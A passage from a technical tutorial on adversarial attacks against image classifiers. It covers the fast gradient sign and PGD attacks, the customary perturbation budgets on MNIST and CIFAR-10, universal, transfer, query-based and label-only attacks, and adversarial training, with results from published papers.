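An MNIST image has 784 values. With weights of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each pixel's change contributes only 0.001 to the score, but if all the contributions have the same sign, together they move the score by $784\times0.001=0.784$. This is large compared with the contribution of the digit itself, which is at most 1.5 if 150 of the pixels are white and the rest black. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical size of the total is $0.001\times\sqrt{784}=0.028$. The aligned change therefore has 28 times the effect of a random one of the same size. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio would be about 55.

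The example simplifies in two ways. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a black pixel can't get darker. If the altered pixels have to stay between 0 and 1, about half of the changes are impossible, and the score moves by about 0.39 instead. Weights also tend to be smaller in networks with more inputs. If they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the effect of the aligned change grows with $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$, and the effect of the random change stays the same.

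Training on random noise does little to protect a network against this attack, for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits after randomly adding or subtracting $\varepsilon$ at each pixel. It mislabelled 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. A network trained with noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ mislabelled 90.4%.

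### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but its loss looks like one close to any given image. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For small changes,

$$L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)\approx L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\delta_i .$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the attacker can choose the best $\delta_i$ for each value separately. The result is the *fast gradient sign method*:

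$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta),y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one forward and one backward pass per image, whereas Carlini and Wagner ran 200,000 optimisation steps for each image and target in their comparison of objectives. For a linear classifier with two classes, the method gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon=0.25$.

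If the linear explanation is right, the same quickly computed step should also cause errors in networks that are not linear. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, a softmax classifier, which has a single layer of weights, mislabelled 99.9% of the altered test digits. A *maxout* network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, mislabelled 89.4%, but it gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%, against 79.3% for the softmax classifier.

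On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of photographs at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Goodfellow and colleagues had preprocessed the photographs so that their values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, about twice that of ordinary CIFAR-10 values on the usual 0-to-1 scale. If the preprocessing only stretched the values, 0.1 would correspond to about 13/255 on the usual scale, rather than the 25/255 it would mean without preprocessing. If the preprocessing also mixed neighbouring pixels, there is no such conversion, because a limit on each processed value is then not a limit on each original pixel. In either case, the 87.15% is not directly comparable with results at 8/255.

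### From one step to many

The one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image. The gradient changes as the pixels change, so some pixels that were worth brightening at the start may later be worth darkening. The attacker cannot correct them because the attack moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in a single step.

The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) changed each value by 1 out of 255 per step, then clipped any change that exceeded the budget. For a budget of $\varepsilon$, the attack ran for the smaller of $\varepsilon+4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ steps, so a budget of 8 took 10 steps. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 out of 255, but larger budgets hardly reduced it further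 until they reached 32. The iterative attack reduced accuracy more than the one-step attack at every budget below 48.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) added a random start. This version, called *projected gradient descent* (PGD), became the standard attack at a fixed budget. For an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows:

1. Add an independent random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every value of the image.
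2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the image back into the allowed region: return any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original to the limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and check the label.
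6. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget permits. The attack succeeds on the image if any of the restarts produces a wrong label.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)};\theta),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. Suppose that a colour value starts at 250 and the budget is 8. The projection keeps it between 242 and 255, because 255 is as bright as it can get. Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it has grown too long.

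The step size and the number of steps have to fit the budget. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel's value can therefore change by up to 0.4, which is enough to reach either limit from the original value but not to cross the 0.6 between the limits. Their most intensive test used 100 steps and 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradients per image. On CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2 out of 255, and 20 of those can cross the whole allowed range more than twice.

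The random start helps because the gradient at the original image can be unusually misleading. It takes almost no extra compute, and even the one-step attack benefits from a small random move beforehand. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten starting points. They also suggest doubling the number of steps, since an attack that improves with more steps hasn't converged. On CIFAR-10 with a maximum change of 8/255, attacks with a step size of 1/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some networks have needed a million.

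A loss with many separate peaks could make all this unreliable, because each restart might climb a different one. Mądry and colleagues checked by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The end points were far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to each other, but their losses were very similar. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients will find much higher peaks than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks may exist. Tests on a few images can't establish the conjecture for every network.

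### Undefended networks at the customary budgets

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under the one-step attack at 0.3. They also attacked two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, an ordinary one and a version with layers ten times as wide, at 8/255 on all 10,000 test images.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | One step | One step after a small random move | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
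|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary width | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Ten times wider | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

The one-step attack alone makes the wider network look more robust than it is. The network withstands that attack on a third of the images, but it withstands twenty small steps within the same budget on only one image in 29. The gap can be far wider in a network trained on one-step examples. One such network scored 95.1% against the one-step attack and 0.0% against PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the one-step attack to demonstrate their linear explanation, and Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only test of a defence.

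Even the 3.5% accuracy overstates how well the wide network resists attack. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD for seven steps on a separately trained copy of the network and tested the original on the resulting images, and its accuracy fell to 0.0%. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who has only a copy, so the direct attack must have missed changes that would have made the network misclassify images. One possible reason is that the loss is almost flat where a network is extremely confident. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so a tiny slope works as well as a steep one, but a slope that the computer rounds to zero gives no direction.

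These results also show the limits of the linear explanation. If the loss were linear over the whole budget, PGD could not improve on a single step. Mądry and colleagues also found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the changes resembled that gradient less as the budget grew. The linear argument explains why a small change to many pixels can have a large effect, but it isn't a good guide to how many images a model will misclassify at 8/255.

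Nearly complete failure is expected, since 8/255 is well above the average minimum distances that Carlini and Wagner found. Almost every undefended network scores close to zero at such a budget, so the test can't show which of two networks is easier to fool. Comparing them requires smaller budgets or a curve of accuracy against budget. Unlike a minimum-distance attack, PGD has to run again for each point on the curve.

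### Where 0.3, 8/255 and 0.5 come from

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the limit of 0.25 on MNIST by noting that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction. They also noted that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues raised the limit to 0.3 without saying why.

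For colour photographs, Kurakin and colleagues limited the change to 16/255 in most of their experiments, because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. Mądry and colleagues chose half of that, 8/255, for CIFAR-10, again without giving a reason. They published their trained networks and invited others to attack them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes how it became common to test new L-infinity attacks on those networks and on another published pair. Anyone who wanted a comparable result had to use the same limit, which is probably why 0.3 and 8/255 became widely used.

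The history of the L2 budget of 0.5 is less clear. Croce and colleagues fixed it, along with 8/255, for their CIFAR-10 leaderboard. They said they took their budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same.

Distances between images offer a partial check on that condition. If two images with different labels are no more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the image halfway between them is within the budget of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L-infinity distance between training images of different classes and found 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. For L2, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives 3.61 for a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Half of each distance is an upper limit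 on the budget.

| Budget | Customary value | Half the smallest distance between classes | Customary value as a share of that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.37 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.031 | 0.106 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 28% |

All three budgets are small enough that the images themselves don't rule out a classifier that withstands every permitted change. The L2 ceiling would probably be somewhat lower with more images, because a larger collection is likely to contain a closer pair. The MNIST budget leaves the least room, and Yang and colleagues list 0.1 rather than 0.3 as the typical value for MNIST. Stating the budget alongside robust accuracy is therefore even more important for MNIST than for CIFAR-10.

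The distances don't show what people can recognise, but *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) includes CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD at larger budgets. At 16 out of 255 the change is barely detectable, while at 30 the class is hard to recognise. The ceiling of 0.106, or 27 out of 255, happens to agree with this. A budget of 8 out of 255 is cautious by either estimate.

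At budgets above 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can score above chance. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Its experiments used only the one-step attack, which moves every value by the full 0.7 and so never produces the grey image.

A similar anomaly appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tested attacks on ballot images. One network had a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255, where the attacker may replace the picture entirely. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so the attack had become worse at finding those changes. The paper also puts the point at which changes start to become noticeable at 16/255, close to the estimate for CIFAR-10, although the images are quite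 different.

The attacks and datasets have changed little. In *Testing the limits*, Zarras et al. (2025) ran the fast gradient sign method, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack on five kinds of network and three datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that simpler networks were sometimes more robust than more complex ones. In 2026, *VanillaBench* still counted RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries under two limits on the size of the change.

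### One change for every image

All of these attackers compute a new change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $v$ that fools a network on most images:

$$\|v\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\big[f(x+v;\theta)\neq f(x;\theta)\big]\ge 1-\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the share of images on which the attacker will accept failure. The probability in this condition is the *fooling ratio*. It counts every image whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right, so it differs slightly from both an attack success rate and an error rate.

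To build $v$, the attacker starts from zero and goes through a set of sample images one at a time. Whenever the current $v$ fails to fool the network on an image, the attacker uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across a boundary, adds it to $v$, and projects the sum back into the budget. The attacker goes through the set repeatedly until $v$ fools the network on enough of the images.

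With an L-infinity budget of 10 out of 255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the labels that networks gave to between 77.8% and 93.7% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. The change doesn't depend heavily on the sample of images used to compute it. A change computed from 500 images fooled one network on more than 30% of new photographs, even though a sample of that size can include at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most of the altered photographs received one of a few dominant labels, which suggested to the researchers that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

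Their experiments did not include CIFAR-10. Hayes and Danezis (2017) ran the same method on that dataset in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, also with a budget of 10 out of 255. They compared it with a method that uses no images from the dataset and with their own method, which trains a second network to turn random numbers into universal perturbations. The error rates below are for images that the attackers had not used.

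| CIFAR-10 network | Error on clean images | Error, method without images | Error, 2016 method | Error, Hayes and Danezis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 8.8% | 20.1% | 57.2% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 6.3% | 36.5% | 76.0% | 85.1% |
| DenseNet | 5.0% | 34.1% | 67.9% | 75.0% |

A shared change is weaker than one fitted to each image. Against the networks of Mądry and colleagues, PGD caused errors on 96.5% and 99.2% of images with a slightly smaller budget, though those networks differ from the ones tested with the shared change. The shared change is still far stronger than random noise, and the attacker can compute it once and add it to new images. In a fully connected network, adding the same $v$ to every image has the same effect as a fixed change to the first layer's biases, as long as no pixel value needs clipping.

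An attacker who knows the correct class of each image can prepare one change per class. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports fooling rates of 87.49% on MNIST at 0.3 and 51.75% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, compared with 8% to 10% for random changes. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower than every result in the table for the 2016 method, even though the 2019 method allows larger changes and uses a separate one for each class. The approximations that make the 2019 method fast seem to weaken it considerably.

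Universal changes can also be targeted. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) used 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images to compute one change for each target label, then tested each change on all 10,000 test images. Changes 5% of the size of the images were barely visible and produced the target label over 80% of the time for every class on two networks. Above 10%, the success rate approached 100%. The changes seemed to contain the shapes of objects from the target class.

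## Attacks made without access to the network's weights

An attacker who can't read the network's weights can't compute the gradients that PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attacks rely on, but has two other options. In a *transfer attack*, they make an adversarial example against their own substitute network and try it on the target. In a *query attack*, they send altered images to the target and use its outputs to choose the next change. A query attack's success rate means little without the query limit, since even a poor method may succeed after a million attempts.

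### Images that fool more than one network

Szegedy and colleagues tested the adversarial examples made for each of their six MNIST models on the other five and found that the examples transfer between models. The table gives the share of training images that each model mislabelled.

| Images altered to fool | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | Sigmoid, 100 units | Sigmoid, 200 units | Autoencoder |
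|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium decay | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong decay | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47.0% | 34.4% |
| Sigmoid, 100 units | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Sigmoid, 200 units | 38.2% | 14.0% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
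| None (unaltered images) | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Error rates between different models ranged from 2% to 87.1%. The three highest rates were all between linear classifiers, and in each case the images came from the model with the stronger weight decay. Transfer in the other direction was poor. The model with strong decay mislabeled 22.7% of the images made for a model with weaker decay, but it already mislabels 21.2% of unaltered images.

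The size of the changes probably explains much of this pattern. The model with strong decay needed the largest changes, and the images made for it transferred best. An image altered just enough to cross one model's boundary can easily fail to cross another's. Szegedy and colleagues also split the training digits in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Images made for one network fooled the other only 5.9% of the time, compared with its 2.1% error rate on clean test digits. When they enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors 2.7% of the time.

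An adversarial image is more likely to transfer if the attacker pushes it well past the substitute's decision boundary. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, raising $\kappa$ does this by requiring a larger lead for the wrong label. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget, which has the same effect, and Mądry and colleagues used it on a separately trained copy of their wide CIFAR-10 network to make images that transferred to the original.

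### Training a substitute on the target's labels

Training a separate copy of the target requires the target's training data, or something close to it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) removed that requirement in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker sees only the labels the target outputs and proceeds as follows.

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as 150 handwritten digits.
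2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train a substitute network on the images and the target's labels.
4. From each image $x$, make a new one, $x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_y(x))$, where $F_y$ is the substitute's output for the label $y$ that the target gave. This doubles the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Attack the substitute with the fast gradient sign method and send the results to the target.

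Step 4 moves each image in a direction where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the new labels help locate the target's boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing query points with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from those points.

The main target was an MNIST network that a commercial service had trained and hosted, with 94.97% accuracy. The attacker started with 150 digits and doubled the set six times, with $\lambda=0.1$, to reach 9,600. The resulting substitute had an accuracy of only 81.20%, but at a budget of 0.3 the target mislabelled 84.24% of 10,000 test digits altered to fool it. When the attacker started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was 67.00% and the target's error rate was 78.72%. Both error rates include digits that the target would have mislabelled anyway, about 5% of the total. The attacker needs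 to query the target only to train the substitute, and can then attack any number of images.

The error rate depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Against a second MNIST target that the researchers trained themselves, attacks using a substitute of the same design produced error rates of 22.35% at a budget of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5. The substitute's design also mattered, though Papernot and colleagues describe its effect as limited. At a budget of 0.4, nine designs gave error rates from 43.48% to 75.74%. The design identical to the target's gave the highest rate, and removing the convolutional layers caused the largest drop.

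### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns a probability for each class, the attacker can measure slopes without a substitute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, nudged one pixel value up and down by a tiny amount $\eta$ and compared the results:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{J(x+\eta e_i)-J(x-\eta e_i)}{2\eta}.$$

Here $J$ is the attacker's objective, $e_i$ changes only value $i$, and $\eta$ is 0.0001. Each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. To avoid paying that at every step, ZOO works on a few values at a time:

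1. Pick 128 pixel values at random.
2. Query the target twice for each value and compute the 128 slopes.
3. Change those values to lower the objective, with step sizes that depend on earlier slopes.
4. Repeat until the objective stops improving.

The objective is Carlini and Wagner's, with log-probabilities in place of logits. This substitution doesn't change the objective's value, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

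Chen and colleagues used the same kind of network as Carlini and Wagner to compare ZOO with the white-box attack and with an attack on a substitute that they trained from 150 images. Each cell gives the success rate and the average L2 length of the change.

| Attack | MNIST, any wrong label | MNIST, chosen label | CIFAR-10, any wrong label | CIFAR-10, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, white-box | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 2.01 | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.38 |
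| ZOO | 100%, 1.50 | 98.9%, 1.99 | 100%, 0.20 | 96.8%, 0.40 |
| Carlini and Wagner on a substitute | 33.3%, 3.61 | 26.7%, 5.27 | 25.3%, 2.97 | 5.3%, 5.74 |

ZOO needed hardly any more distortion than the white-box attack, but it needed many queries. Each round takes 256 queries, with a limit of 3,000 rounds on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. That allows up to 768,000 queries on MNIST and 256,000 on CIFAR-10 for each value of the constant $c$, and the attack tries up to nine values. Most runs probably stopped earlier, but Chen and colleagues report minutes per image rather than queries.

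Attacks using the substitute did much worse, especially when the attacker wanted a particular label. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method on the substitute had a 76.1% success rate when any wrong label counted, but with a perturbation budget of 0.4, nearly 13 times the usual 8/255.

### Random search

An attacker can also skip the slopes entirely and keep whatever change happens to help. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made this efficient by changing a whole square of pixels at once. With an L-infinity budget, the attack works like this:

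1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour up or down by the full $\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a random position for a square. For each colour, decide at random whether to move the whole square to the upper or the lower limit.
3. Query the target. Keep the change if it reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and otherwise undo it.
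4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

A square that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 photograph, for example, is 7 pixels wide. In a run of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50 and 200 queries and then at longer intervals. Throughout the run, almost every pixel value differs from the original by the maximum amount allowed. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares to match the filters of convolutional networks, and stripes because they found such networks especially sensitive to them.

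Square Attack doesn't use or estimate gradients, so a defence that makes gradients useless doesn't stop it. This is why AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for RobustBench, includes it.

### Attacks that see only the label

A label gives the attacker much less to work with, since most small changes to an image leave it the same. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with this by starting from an image that the target already gets wrong and moving it towards the original. Their Boundary Attack has these steps:

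1. Draw random pixels until the target gives a wrong label. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original. Undo any step that restores the correct label.
4. Adjust the step sizes. Close to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long.
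5. Stop when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

Brendel and colleagues tested 1,000 images from each dataset on Carlini and Wagner's networks. They reported median squared distances per value, which convert to the L2 lengths below.

| Attack | Access to the target | MNIST, median L2 | CIFAR-10, median L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Weights | 1.31 | 0.15 |
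| DeepFool | Weights | 1.84 | 0.13 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels only | 1.68 | 0.13 |

On CIFAR-10, the label-only attack found slightly smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack run at its default settings. So hiding the weights and scores does not make an undefended network harder to fool if the attacker can make enough queries.

The Boundary Attack is slow because its sideways steps are blind. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimated a useful direction from the labels instead. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attacker adds noise until the label changes, then uses binary search to find the boundary between the noisy image and the original. At the boundary, the attacker tries many small random changes $u_1,\dots,u_B$ and averages them:

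$$\hat g=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}s_b\,u_b,\qquad s_b=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if the label is wrong}\\-1&\text{if it is correct.}\end{cases}$$

The average points roughly straight across the boundary. The attacker moves in that direction, searches for the boundary again and repeats. Averaging only works near the boundary, where the labels differ from one random change to the next. Elsewhere the labels would all be the same, so the attacker couldn't use them to find a direction. HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary Attack against several defended MNIST networks when both used the same number of queries.

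### Counting queries

Recent attacks need far fewer queries than ZOO's limits allow. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compares three of them on a CIFAR-10 network with 94.98% clean accuracy, counting only the 9,498 test images that the network labelled correctly. These include SimBA, an older random search that tries one direction at a time, and RIBA, the paper's new method. *STROKE* (2026) tests a different network and covers part of the image with strokes, so its budget is measured by the area covered.

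| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Budget | Goal | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 8/255 | Any wrong label | 99.81% | 233 |
| Square Attack | 8/255 | Any wrong label | 100% | 147 |
| RIBA | 8/255 | Any wrong label | 100% | 107 |
| STROKE | About 5% of the area | Any wrong label | 100% | 56 |
| STROKE | About 5% of the area | Chosen label | 100% | 186 |

The median for Square Attack was 67 queries, so a minority of difficult images account for much of its average. STROKE, which was limited to 5,000 queries per image, needs fewer queries than RIBA, but it can paint over about 51 pixels completely, so the two averages don't show which method searches better.

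The average number of queries also depends on how researchers count failed attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90 images after 100 queries each and fails on 10 images after 5,000 each. The average is 100 over the successes alone, but 590 if each failure counts as 5,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues plot the average over successes, while *GRAPE* (2026) counts each failure as the full limit of 2,000 queries on MNIST or 4,000 on CIFAR-10. *GRAPE* also allows changes of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, more than six times 8/255.

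Label-only attacks now need fewer queries too. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-100, which has photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes. RayS, a label-only attack, succeeded 94.38% of the time with an average of 207 queries, while the paper's own method reached 97.79% with 2.19. An attacker can't learn much about a target from two queries, so most of the information presumably came from other networks, as in a transfer attack.

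Pure transfer remains less reliable at small perturbation budgets. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a 70.79% success rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a transfer attack using image generators, compared with 55.43% for the best earlier method, which had 150,000 queries. Square Attack averages 147 queries per image, so with 150,000 it could fool an undefended network on about 1,000 images. Training a substitute saves queries only if the attacker has more images than that to attack.

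### Changing a single pixel

The smallest possible L0 budget is one pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for the best pixel using the target's probabilities. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, which makes 17 billion possible changes, too many to try them all. They used *differential evolution*, which improves a population of candidate solutions:

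1. Create 400 candidates, each with a random position and colour.
2. Make 400 new candidates, each by combining three randomly chosen old ones.
3. Compare each new candidate with one old candidate and keep whichever gives the wrong label a higher probability.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations.

On 500 correctly labelled photographs from the original CIFAR-10 test set, altering one pixel was enough to change the label for 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of images on three networks. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, the rates were 3.6% to 6.0%.

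Su and colleagues report a much higher figure, 68.36%, in their abstract, but it comes from a different test set, taken from the competition site Kaggle, which includes blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged images. They also included images that the networks had mislabelled, and treated the network's own label as the true one. The attack used 12,400 to 20,000 queries per image on average. Random one-pixel changes altered the label for 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of these images, so on two of the networks many labels could be changed without a guided search.

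Su and colleagues' attack could change a single pixel by any amount. On the Kaggle images, the average change was 123 to 145 out of 255 per colour, which gives an L2 length of roughly 0.8 to 1.0, well above the customary budget of 0.5. They argue that their results weaken Goodfellow's explanation, in which many tiny changes add up, because they changed only one pixel. But one large change to a sensitive pixel and thousands of tiny aligned changes can both move a score, and the single-pixel attack failed on most of the original test images.

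### Why one change fools different networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer between networks because they exploit real patterns in the data, which different networks learn independently. Transfer would be hard to explain if adversarial examples were accidents of one network's training.

A *feature* in their sense is any number computed from the image. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $\phi$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change within the budget:

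$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]>0\quad\text{(useful)},\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]>0\quad\text{(robustly useful)}.$$

Suppose photographs of frogs had a faint texture that brightened certain pixels by 2 out of 255, while other photographs had one that darkened those pixels by the same amount. The texture would help a network recognise frogs, but an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 could easily reverse it. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using the texture.

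Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in CIFAR-10 with an experiment on the training data:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training photograph, choose a new label $t$, either at random or by a fixed rule that maps each class to another.
3. Alter the photograph slightly so that the network labels it $t$.
4. Store the altered photograph with the label $t$. To a person, a picture of a dog may now have the label "cat".
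5. Train a new network from scratch on these photographs alone.
6. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new network labelled 63.3% of clean test photographs correctly when the labels in step 2 were random, and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Both figures are far above chance, though below the 95.3% from ordinary training. The adversarial changes must therefore have contained information about what the classes look like in unaltered photographs.

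The 43.7% is the more convincing figure, despite being lower. With random labels, the alteration might add a trace of visible shape from the new class, and Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, a network that learns from visible shapes will give wrong answers on real images. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", for example, a network that relies on the shape of a dog will call real dogs cats.

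To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the photographs relabelled by the fixed rule. Designs that scored higher on clean images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network. This fits the idea that they had learned the same fragile features as the original. But five designs is a small sample, and a design that resembles the original network might score high on both measures for some other reason.

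Other accounts treat adversarial examples as flaws. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that they lie in rare pockets, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every image. Other researchers blamed overfitting to a limited training set, or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. None of these accounts on its own predicts that a network could learn to recognise real cats from adversarially altered dogs. Overfitting also does not easily explain why adversarial examples transferred between networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST.

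Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that were designed not to transfer, and networks trained on them failed to learn a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one source. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) develops this distinction, calling examples "adversarial bugs" if they come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. A separately trained network would probably not share those blind spots, so a mixture of the two kinds could help explain why transfer often succeeds on some images and fails on others.

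## Networks trained to resist, and the standard benchmark

*Adversarial training* trains a network on adversarial examples, with new ones generated against the network as it learns. This discourages it from relying on fragile features. In the invented frog example, the attacker would reverse the texture in the training images. Weights that rely on the texture would then lead to wrong labels, so training would shrink them.

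### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the input attack, and the outer minimum is training. The training loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights and a new random start.
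3. Compute the average loss on the altered images, with their correct labels.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Step 4 treats the altered images as constants, even though the images PGD produces depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The attacker's best choice is $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$, which makes the loss $\varepsilon|\theta|$. The slope of $\varepsilon|\theta|$ in $\theta$ is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$, and $\theta\delta$ has the same slope if $\delta$ stays fixed at the attacker's choice. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Most networks have a loss with corners, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial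 loss still fell steadily during training.

The attack in step 2 has to be strong. Networks trained on one-step examples at a large budget fail against PGD because they overfit to the narrow range of examples that the one-step attack produces.

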